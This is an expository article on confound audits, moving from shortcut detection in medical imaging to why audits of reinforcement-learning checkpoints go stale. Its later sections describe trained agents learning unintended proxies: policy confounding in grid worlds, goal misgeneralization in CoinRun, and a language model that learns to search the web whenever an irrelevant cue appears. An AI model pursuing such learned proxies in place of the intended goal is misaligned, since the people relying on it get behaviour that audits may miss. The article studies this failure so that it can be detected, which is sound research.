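# Why confound audits of one policy checkpoint go stale as reinforcement training continues

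## What a confound audit is and what it assumes in diagnostic imaging

A confound audit tests whether a trained system gets its right answers by relying on a confounder, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. A decision rule that relies on a confounder is called a shortcut. Researchers in diagnostic imaging have developed several ways to run such audits, mostly on models that no longer change. Systems in reinforcement training, which learn by trying things and receiving a score, may also rely on confounders. But these systems change with every training step, so an audit result may no longer describe the current system.

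A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is the usual teaching example. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Hospital archives therefore hold many images of a collapsed lung with a drain. A model trained on those images can score well by detecting the drain, which is of little use for patients who haven't had treatment yet.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested whether a classifier uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. They trained it on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tested it on images from both CheXpert and another public collection, NIH-CXR14. Two data-science students marked the drains in the CheXpert test images, and a radiologist had already marked those in the NIH images. Every test set held 300 images with a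 pneumothorax and 300 without. The sets differed only in whether all, half or none of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of sick patients a model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as one moves the threshold for raising an alarm. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For the models with the most training data (24,000 images), the mean AUCs were:

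| Pneumothorax images in the test set | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

An earlier study by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar pattern on NIH images, with 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

However, the test sets contain no images of a drain without a pneumothorax, so some of the gap could have a cause other than the shortcut. The lungs that received a drain may have collapsed further, making the pneumothorax easier to spot. Images of a drain beside a fully re-expanded lung would separate the two explanations, because a model that detects drains would wrongly flag them as showing a pneumothorax. Without such images, the gap is good evidence of a shortcut but doesn't reliably measure the size of its effect.

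The table also shows how much the overall AUC depends on the mix of cases. Because AUC is an average over the positive images, the score for any mix is roughly *w* × 0.847 + (1 − *w*) × 0.767 on CheXpert, where *w* is the share of pneumothorax patients who have a drain. At *w* = 0.5 this gives 0.807, close to the measured 0.810. The same model would score 0.839 in a ward where nine in ten of these patients have drains, and 0.767 in an emergency department where none of them has one yet.

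### How auditors look for shortcuts

Comparing subgroups, as in the drain study, is the simplest method. The auditor labels the test images for an attribute, splits them by it and scores each group separately. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, showed how badly a pooled score can mislead. Their breast-cancer model reached an AUC of 0.945 on a combined set of American and British exams, but only 0.838 on the American exams alone and 0.892 on the British ones. Cancers made up 31.4% of the British screening exams but only 0.9% of the American ones. As a result, roughly three quarters of the cancer/non-cancer pairs in the pooled set consist of a British cancer and an American non-cancer, and a model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the two countries' images apart.

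To measure how much the model relied on this shortcut, the researchers built two lopsided test sets. The first paired British cancers with American non-cancers, so the shortcut gave the right answer. The second swapped the countries, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The model's AUCs on the two sets differed by 0.367.

Subgroup comparison works only for attributes that somebody has recorded. Testing on another hospital's images doesn't require recorded attributes, because a shortcut specific to one hospital should fail at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. It scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of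 the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two hospitals' pooled test set.

They then tested whether the model exploited this imbalance. They drew training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Still, a stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana, which is hard to explain unless the model was exploiting the imbalance.

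A drop in performance at a new hospital is thus much more informative than the absence of one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well at new hospitals as at old ones, and that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. A classifier that uses such features keeps some of its performance at a new hospital, so external data alone may not expose the shortcut. Zech and colleagues had made the same point about chest tubes, which accompany pneumothorax almost everywhere because they are part of ordinary medical practice.

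A more direct approach is to deliberately break the link between the confounder and the answer. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs on images selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The model scored 0.79 on both the original test set and a balanced one, in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, so an auditor who used only those two sets would have seen no drop. On an inverted set, where the link was reversed in 95% of cases, it scored 0.46, worse than guessing. A second model, trained on rebalanced data, scored 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84 on the same three sets.

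Auditors can also edit single images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small "left" and "right" markers that technicians place on X-rays between a COVID-positive image and a COVID-negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of nearly 280, and the odds for the negative image rose by far more. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size a thousand times, which had much smaller effects. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) planted a confounder by adding compression artefacts to photographs of skin lesions, more often to malignant ones. They then tested the resulting models on a set in which every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did. As the planted link grew stronger, the models' performance fell below chance. Because the researchers made both versions of each image, they knew what differed between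 them.

All of this presupposes some idea of which features to test. The same group's later method, G-AUDIT, is a way of drawing up the list. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, score each recorded attribute of a dataset on two quantities. *Utility* is how much the attribute tells one about the diagnosis. For an attribute *A* and a diagnosis *Y* it is the mutual information

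MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and H(*Y* | *A*) is what remains of it once one knows the attribute. *Detectability* is how well a network can read the attribute off the image. To measure it, they train a separate network to predict *A* from the images, in rotation, so that each image receives its prediction from a network that never trained on it. They then compute the mutual information between the true and the predicted values. An attribute is a risk when both quantities are high: it has to carry information about the answer, and a model has to be able to see it.

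Measures of detectability can mislead when an attribute correlates with the disease, because a network can guess the attribute by diagnosing the disease, without seeing any trace of the attribute itself. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving images unchanged and assigning them "artefact" labels that correlated with malignancy. Networks still predicted the labels well above chance. Measuring detectability separately among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem. When Pavlak and colleagues controlled for diagnosis in this way, the apparent detectability disappeared.

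In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the attributes G-AUDIT ranked highest were the year of collection (utility 0.052, detectability 0.862) and the original image height (0.050 and 0.887), even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Few people would have thought to test either attribute, and both are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly detectable (0.424) but had a utility of zero. To find out how much a utility of 0.05 matters, Drenkow and colleagues planted a perfectly visible mark with about the same utility, reversed its link to the diagnosis at test time, and saw AUC fall by about 0.2. Someone with medical knowledge still has to review the ranking, because a feature that is really related to the disease will also score high on both measures. G-AUDIT examines only the data, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not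 that a given model uses it.

Shortcut testing, or ShorT, takes up that second problem. The difficulty is that a model can carry information about, say, a patient's age without using it improperly, and that age may be a legitimate clue to disease. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proceed as follows:

1. Train the diagnostic model. Then freeze its internal features and fit a simple predictor of age on top of them. The smaller the error of that predictor, the more age information the model encodes.
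2. Retrain the model many times with an extra output that predicts age, and vary how strongly that output influences the shared features, from encouraging them to encode age to pushing age out of them. The main experiment used 25 settings with five random starts each, 125 models in all.
3. For every model, measure how much its error rates vary with patients' age.
4. Check whether the models that encode more age also have more unequal error rates. If they do, the training set-up produces an age shortcut.

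For fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the age predictor's error and the inequality was −0.224 on the original data. (It is negative because a larger error means less age information.) When the researchers dropped images to widen the age gap between sick and healthy patients to about 11 years, the correlation became −0.668, and when they matched the ages it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a skin model for acne, changing how much age the model encoded had no clear effect on its unequal performance across ages, even though it encoded age strongly and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. So neither a correlation in the data nor the model's encoding of the attribute is enough to establish a shortcut. Brown and colleagues note that their test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how large it is.

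### What an audit result asserts, and how it expires

Suppose an auditor has tested a model *f* on a distribution of cases *D* for each feature *a* on a list *L*. A quantitative result then has the form

Δₐ(*f*, *D*) = S(*f*, *D*) − S(*f*, *D*ₐ), for each *a* in *L*,

where S is a score such as AUC and *D*ₐ is the same kind of case with the link between *a* and the right answer removed or reversed. In words: this model, on this distribution of cases, depends by this much on these listed features. Dropping any of the qualifiers makes the claim false or at least unsupported. In the chest-drain study, the same models lost 0.080 between the all-drain and no-drain tests on CheXpert and 0.156 on NIH images, so even for a fixed model there is no such thing as *the* dependence on drains.

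Several of the methods above support only part of this statement. G-AUDIT describes *D* but not *f*. ShorT retrains a family of models, so its results describe a way of training more than the one model a hospital would install. An external test can measure a drop in score but doesn't link the drop to a feature.

The formula has three ingredients that can move, and each of them gives the result a way to stop being true.

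The distribution of cases, *D*, can change while the model stays the same. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives the example of a model that catches every sick patient on scanners from manufacturer A but only half of them on scanners from manufacturer B. The model catches 95% of sick patients overall when 90% of the images come from A, but only 55% when 90% come from B.

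**The model's dependence changes.** Here *f* changes while *D* stays fixed. Tsue and colleagues retrained their mammography model after sampling cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries. On the same two imbalanced test sets, the AUC gap shrank from 0.367 to 0.092, so the old figure overstated the retrained model's gap. Retraining doesn't always reduce the gap, and the pneumonia experiments show that different training data can strengthen a shortcut instead.

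An audit tests only the features on its list *L*, which is always short, so it cannot detect when a feature missing from the list begins to matter. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy. They learned why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted, which nobody had listed as a possible confound. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Kooi notes that developers generally lack annotations for all the features a model could exploit, which makes such shortcuts much harder to find and fix.

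Confound audits can go stale in fewer ways in diagnostic imaging, because the audited model is normally frozen. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same image gets the same score on the day of the audit and two years later. The model's dependence on a given feature therefore can't change. Freezing the model also limits the problem of features the audit missed. A frozen model's response to inverted colours, for example, was there from the start, and it can begin to matter only if the hospital buys new scanners or sends different patients to the old ones. An audit of a frozen model can therefore go stale only when the cases change.

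A diagnostic model's scores also have almost no influence on which cases it receives later, because patients come to hospital when they are ill and a doctor orders the X-ray. (This would be somewhat less true at a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to scan again.) This is partly why it is reasonable to use a fixed test set, a collection of cases chosen once and reused unchanged for every evaluation. If the test set resembled the hospital's patients last year, and the patients and equipment have changed little since, it still does.

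Patients and equipment do change. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays that one institution collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. The two sets overlap in time, so the passage of time is only one possible explanation, but a loss of 0.09 within one institution is about as large as the drain effect on CheXpert. Some manufacturers also update their imaging models after approval, under rules that regulators have written for such updates, and each update gives the auditor a new *f*. Still, changes in a hospital, such as a new scanner, patient population or software version, come from outside and at a pace that people can usually follow.

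### What is different in reinforcement training

A language model learning to write computer programs illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement training. The *policy* is the rule, here the trained network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *state* is the policy's input when it acts, which for a language model is the prompt plus everything produced so far. The *action* is the next small piece of text. The policy adds pieces until the program is finished, then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the attempt, such as 1 if the program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 if it fails. One complete attempt, with its states, actions and reward, is a *rollout*.

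Training repeats a short cycle, often for thousands of steps. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable. The adjusted policy produces the next batch. From time to time, the developers save a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*.

An auditor can treat a checkpoint just as a radiology researcher treats a frozen model. The checkpoint no longer changes, so a careful result about it stays true for the cases audited. But training continues from the checkpoint, and people usually want to know about the policy in training now or the one at the end of the run. Those policies lack the protection that freezing the model gives the radiology researcher, because every training step changes the network and may change what it depends on.

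The second protection is also lost, because a policy generates most of its own states, whereas a radiology model receives its images from the hospital. The prompts may come from a fixed collection, but everything after the prompt is the policy's own output, so the *state distribution*, how often a given policy encounters each state, depends on the policy. If π stands for the policy and *d*π for its state distribution, an auditor now measures Δₐ(π, *d*π) instead of Δₐ(*f*, *D*), which had two separate inputs. A single training step can therefore change the network and the cases at once.

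## How a changing policy changes the states it meets and the confounders in them

Each action of a policy helps determine the next state, so a small change in its choices can grow over a rollout. For a language model one can write this dependence out in full. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider the state just before the policy writes its *t*-th piece of text. It consists of the prompt *x* and the earlier pieces *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, and the policy π reaches it with probability

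*d*ₜ(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) = P(*x*) × π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × π(*y*ₜ₋₁ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₂).

Taken over all positions, these probabilities make up the policy's state distribution. A training step may alter every factor except P(*x*).

### How far the state distribution can move

To put a limit on the change, one first needs a measure of how much two policies differ in a single state. The usual choice is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to each option *v*:

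TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*v*) − Q(*v*)|.

If one policy writes "return" next with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.31, and the extra 0.01 comes from "print", their total variation in that state is 0.01. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. This is useful to an auditor because "the rollout contains feature *a*" is an event.

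Now suppose that two policies differ by at most ε in every state. How different can their complete rollouts be? The answer follows from a standard fact, which *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among its technical lemmas. One can draw a pair of outcomes, one from P and one from Q, in such a way that the two draws depend on each other. The total variation between P and Q equals the smallest probability of a mismatch that any such way of drawing can achieve. The argument then runs as follows:

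1. Give both policies the same prompt, and let them share any chance events in the environment.
2. As long as the two rollouts are identical, both policies are in the same state, where they differ by at most ε. One can therefore draw their next actions so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. All *T* actions of the rollout then match with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*.
4. The rollouts therefore differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*, and the total variation between the two distributions of rollouts can't exceed that.

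For a rollout of 100 actions, ε = 0.01 gives a limit of 63% and ε = 0.001 gives 9.5%. Longer rollouts loosen the limit quickly:

| Largest difference in any state (ε) | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 34% |

Suppose an auditor finds a feature in 2% of a checkpoint's rollouts, each 100 actions long. If a later policy differs from that checkpoint by at most 0.001 in every state, the feature's frequency can rise by at most 9.5 percentage points, to 11.5%. These differences can also accumulate over training. Ten training steps that each move the policy by up to 0.001 can move it by up to 0.01, which raises the limit on the increase from 9.5 to 63 percentage points. Small differences don't grow this way in radiology, where a new version of an X-ray model that gives a different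 answer on at most 1% of images does so for at most 1% of patients.

These percentages are worst cases, not forecasts. Policies reach the limit only if their differences never cancel out. For example, the old policy might never write a debugging statement, while the new one does so with probability ε at every position and otherwise behaves identically. The share of the new policy's rollouts with at least one debugging statement is then exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. But the calculation also counts two programs as different when only a variable name differs, and it assumes the largest difference in every state. Li and colleagues show that such worst cases become uninformative for long outputs. They apply a related classical bound, which limits the error in predicting a new policy's average reward from an old policy's rollouts. For 4,096 tokens and a very small difference at each, the bound allows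 an error of 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound from the average difference between the policies, which grows more slowly with length and so suits long responses better.

But an average can hide a large change. Li and colleagues describe two policies that agree everywhere except in one state, which the old policy reaches with a tiny probability *p*. However strongly the policies disagree in that state, their average difference shrinks towards zero as *p* does. An auditor who compares two checkpoints on typical rollouts of the older one would conclude that almost nothing has changed, and would be badly wrong if the newer policy visits the rare state often. A small limit ε on the largest difference in any state can therefore justify keeping an old audit result, but nobody can check every state of a language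 model, so any value of ε is in practice an estimate. If the limit is large, the old result may still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed.

Researchers met the same problem much earlier in imitation learning, where a system learns from recordings of an expert, such as someone steering a car in a racing game. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the usual assumption of machine learning, that training and test cases come from the same distribution, fails because the learner's own actions determine its later states. Suppose the learner errs in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If it always stayed on the expert's route, it would make about *T*ε mistakes in *T* steps. But one mistake can take it to states the expert never visited, where it has no training and may keep making mistakes until the end. The total can therefore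 be of the order of *T*²ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is about 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction and slowly shifting control from the expert to the learner, so that the learner gained experience of the states it would itself produce. An auditor who tests a new policy on an old checkpoint's states has much the same problem, because the new policy may reach states that the old one did not.

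### Policy confounding

A change in the state distribution doesn't have to create a confounder, because the new states might contain the same features in the same relation to the reward as before. But in *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain that this relation often changes because the policy's own behaviour creates a spurious correlation between features of the state and the reward or later states. They call this problem *policy confounding*.

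The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with a start on the left and two goals, one green and one purple, on the right. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal. It earns +1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 per step. It can always see its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

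The agent has to remember the signal only at first. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location shows which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and walk to the nearest goal. This habit is optimal as long as the agent stays on the path it took. It fails in the test version of the maze, where a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other.

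Suau and colleagues describe the difference in terms of *state representations*, which keep some features of the state and ignore the rest. A representation is *Markov* if those features are enough to predict the reward and the next representation for any action in any state. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation is the signal and the current location. A representation is *π-Markov* if it allows these predictions for the actions that the policy π takes in the states it visits. For a policy that always follows the two paths, the location alone is π-Markov from the first move onwards. A π-Markov representation never needs more features than a Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. Suau and colleagues also prove that if a second policy chooses only among actions that the first might take, the second never needs more features than the first. So as a policy stops trying some actions,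 it may be able to ignore features it needed before.

The formal definition contrasts observing a feature with setting it. Let Φ(*s*) be the features that the representation keeps in state *s*, and let *R*π be the reward under policy π. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action *a*,

*R*π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation. The left side is the reward in those states with features Φ(*s*) that the policy reaches by itself. On the right, the do-operator, which comes from the theory of causal inference, stands for an intervention. Someone sets those features by hand and considers every state that has them, whether or not the policy would ever visit it. If one *observes* a well-trained agent at the green goal, the reward is +1, because the agent is there only after a green signal.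 If one *puts* the agent at the green goal, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

A small calculation shows how the correlation grows during training. Suppose that green and purple signals are equally likely and that the agent takes the matching path with probability *p*. Write +1 for the green signal and for the upper path, and −1 for the purple signal and for the lower path. Signal and path then both average 0, and their product is +1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability 1 − *p*. Their correlation is therefore

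*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

The correlation between location and the signal is 0.10 at an early checkpoint with *p* = 0.55 and 0.98 at a later one with *p* = 0.99. An auditor who checks only the early checkpoint finds almost no sign that location could stand in for the signal. The mutual information between them, which G-AUDIT uses to measure utility, rises from about 0.007 bits to 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1.

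The incentive to use the shortcut grows at the same rate. An agent that forgets the signal and walks to the nearest goal earns an average of 2*p* − 1, ignoring step penalties. Remembering the signal would earn 1, so the extra reward available to reinforce remembering falls from 0.90 per rollout at the early checkpoint to only 0.02 at the later one.

The training tasks are the same at both checkpoints, with the same maze and a signal that is green half the time. The link between location and signal exists only in the rollouts, so an auditor who inspected only the tasks would find no link at either checkpoint.

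Features that have nothing to do with the task can also become predictive. In another example from *Bad Habits*, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and can see both its location and the number of steps since the start. If the agent moves at random, the step count alone can't replace the location. But an agent that always makes the same moves is always in the same place at step 7, so it can navigate by the step count alone. An auditor listing possible confounders early in training would have had little reason to include the step count.

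### What the grid-world experiments found

Suau and colleagues tested whether trained networks actually use such correlations, with two common training algorithms. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning that it trains on rollouts from the current policy and then discards them. DQN is *off-policy*. It keeps a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and trains on random samples from it, so each update draws on a mixture of older and newer policies. The researchers ran both algorithms in three grid worlds, with 10 random seeds each, and regularly tested the agents in the original environment and in an altered version:

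- In the **Frozen T-Maze**, the altered version adds the ice.
- In **Key2Door**, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The altered version starts it near the door without the key.
- In **Diversion**, the agent can see its row and column at all times, but its best route never leaves the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. The altered version puts a sign in the way that forces it into the bottom row.

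PPO showed the same pattern in all three. The agents' average return in the altered environment first rose along with their return in the original one, then fell as they settled on one route. An auditor who tested the altered environment only near the peak would have concluded that the agents coped well with being off their usual route. Tests in the original environment would also have missed the change, because following one route works well there.

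The researchers also repeated a simple confound test during training in the T-Maze. They gave the policy network the same history twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no influence. After 10,000 steps, it strongly influenced actions in the upper right part of the maze, near the goals, where the agent had learned to consult its memory. That influence had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence at the starting cell had grown. The finding that the agent uses the signal to choose its goal was therefore correct for the 10,000-step checkpoint, but at 100,000 steps the agent used the signal only for its first move.

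DQN agents performed optimally in both versions of each environment, and continued to do so long after they had found the best route. This depended on the size of the replay buffer. With room for 100,000 experiences, the buffer still held rollouts in which the agent had wandered about, and in those the location didn't give away the signal. With room for only 10,000, the old rollouts soon dropped out, the latest policies' habits filled the buffer, and performance in the icy maze declined. (Old rollouts help here as training data. Using them to audit a newer policy is another matter, because the auditor would have to reweight them.)

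Random actions can have a similar effect to a large buffer. When random actions replaced 20% of the PPO agent's own in the T-Maze, its performance on ice no longer fell after it had found the best route. A DQN agent with the small buffer also did well when it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. Random actions helped in Diversion too, but they were not enough in Key2Door.

A later paper by the first author suggests why. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, and calculates how often it has the key when it is at location 6, close to the door. The calculation covers five policies, from one that moves at random to one that takes the best action 90% of the time:

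| Probability of taking the best action | Share of visits to location 6 with the key | Visits without the key, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0.832 | 168 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 69 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 or fewer |

Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key by the time it gets near the door, so no amount of random action would completely remove the link between having the key and being near the door. If random actions replace 20% of a perfect agent's choices, and half of those are right by luck, the agent still takes the best action 90% of the time and almost never reaches location 6 without the key. This shows that making 20% of actions random can add very little variety, though it doesn't fully explain the earlier result because the two versions of the environment differ.

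The table also shows that an auditor who relies on observation ends up with too little data as training proceeds. To learn whether the agent checks for the key, the auditor has to compare visits with and without it. A thousand visits to location 6 supply 168 useful cases under the random policy and practically none under the best one. Medical practice left a similar gap in the chest-drain study, whose test sets held no images of a drain without a pneumothorax. The agent's gap develops during training, and the auditor can fill it only by intervening, for example by starting the agent at location 6 without the key.

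*Breaking Habits* also qualifies the earlier finding about PPO. Many algorithms don't train on the raw value of an action but on its *advantage*, the difference between that value and the average value of the agent's situation. Suppose the agent's estimate of the average takes only the location into account. Suau shows that the advantage of action *a* in state *s* then equals

(1 − *P*) × (*Q* − *Q̃*),

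where *P* is the probability of that state and action given the location, *Q* is the value of the action there, and *Q̃* is the average value of the alternatives. The factor 1 − *P* shrinks the effect of common experiences and preserves that of rare ones. At location 6, moving right with the key always has a value of 1, but its advantage falls from 0.305 under the random policy to 0.006 under the best of the five. Moving right without the key always has a value of 0, and its advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994. The rare visits without the key thus have a large effect on the agent when they do occur.

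In Suau's experiments, PPO agents that trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three environments, while agents that trained on raw values did badly. The PPO agents in the earlier paper had also used advantages, yet they failed. Suau's hypothesis is that they failed because most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard size, which removes the helpful weighting. When he switched this step on in Key2Door, the agents again failed in the altered version. Larger batches partly made up for training on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. So policy confounding is not an inevitable result of on-policy training. But auditing is harder because two runs with the same tasks and the same reward may differ in their confounders because of one line in the training code.

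It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger systems. Suau and colleagues built the environments to expose the problem, and they leave open how much it matters in realistic settings. They point to earlier reports that look like instances of it, such as game-playing agents that relied on the timer or on background clouds, and simulated robots that failed when they started from postures their own policies never produced. But a language model in training works on many different prompts, which should make its rollouts more varied than an agent's walks through one maze. The maze experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how large its effect is in a language model.

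Suau and colleagues also expect policy confounding mainly after the policy has settled, though they add that confounding earlier in training may stop a policy from improving further. While the policy is still changing a lot, correlations come and go, so the network is unlikely to adapt to any of them. After the policy settles, training repeats the same few trajectories many times, and the network may forget that a feature it no longer needs was once important. If this is right, early audits are the least informative about policy confounding. A flat reward curve isn't a good reason to stop auditing either, because this forgetting may continue while the reward stays the same.

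### Confounders that the training tasks supply

Many confounders in reinforcement training don't come from the policy. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on things the car can't observe, the sun and people's daily routines, so they are correlated even though brightness doesn't cause traffic. In the paper's mathematical model, the hidden cause varies according to a fixed distribution, whatever the car does. An auditor could therefore measure the link between brightness and traffic before training begins, just as G-AUDIT does for a set of medical images, and the measurement would stay valid as long as the roads stayed the same. The link between path and signal in the T-Maze can't be measured before training, because it doesn't exist until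 the policy creates it.

The best-known experiment with a confounder of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end. Running to the right had earned the full reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn than looking for the coin.

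Auditing even this simple shortcut requires a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident and can look partly successful. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

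The designers had supplied the confounder, so they could also remove it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Some shortcuts are harder to remove. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region in the upper right corner. Agents kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

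A study of language models shows why a confounder can need several audits even when it stays fixed in the tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set held 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

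The researchers then added an irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. They used three cues, each in its own training run of 30 steps: a made-up label that looked like the reference number of a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer inside "answer" tags. None of the cues contained information about whether a search was necessary.

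To test for a shortcut, the researchers took maths problems the model hadn't trained on and presented each one twice, with the cue and without it. Since the problem is the same both times, a difference in the rate of searches measures the effect of the cue. This amounts to setting the feature by intervention, the right-hand side of the definition of policy confounding, and it is possible here because anyone can add a label to a prompt. The table gives the increase in searches due to the cue, in percentage points, for problems from DeepMath (the source of the training problems) and from GSM8K, another collection of maths problems:

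| Cue | Before training (DeepMath / GSM8K) | After training without the cue | After training with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | −0.2 / +0.1 | −0.3 / +1.4 | +19.9 / +39.2 |
| "Reference" tag | 0.0 / +0.2 | +1.0 / +1.4 | +7.7 / +20.1 |
| "Answer" tags | −0.2 / +0.4 | +1.5 / +1.8 | +21.7 / +9.5 |

The first column is in effect an audit of the starting checkpoint. It tests for the right confounder with a sound method and finds no effect. Thirty training steps later, the model searches the web in 40.1% of the GSM8K problems when the web-index label is present, compared with 0.9% when it is absent.

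An audit of final answers alone would have nearly missed this. On the same problems, the model was right 83.0% of the time with the label and 84.4% without it, because it could ignore the useless search results and still solve the problem. The gap was larger for the "answer" tags, where accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it.

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. These cues had little or no effect on the use of Python for factual questions. In their view, the results differed because a cue can become attached to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. During training, the model's validation accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths problems.

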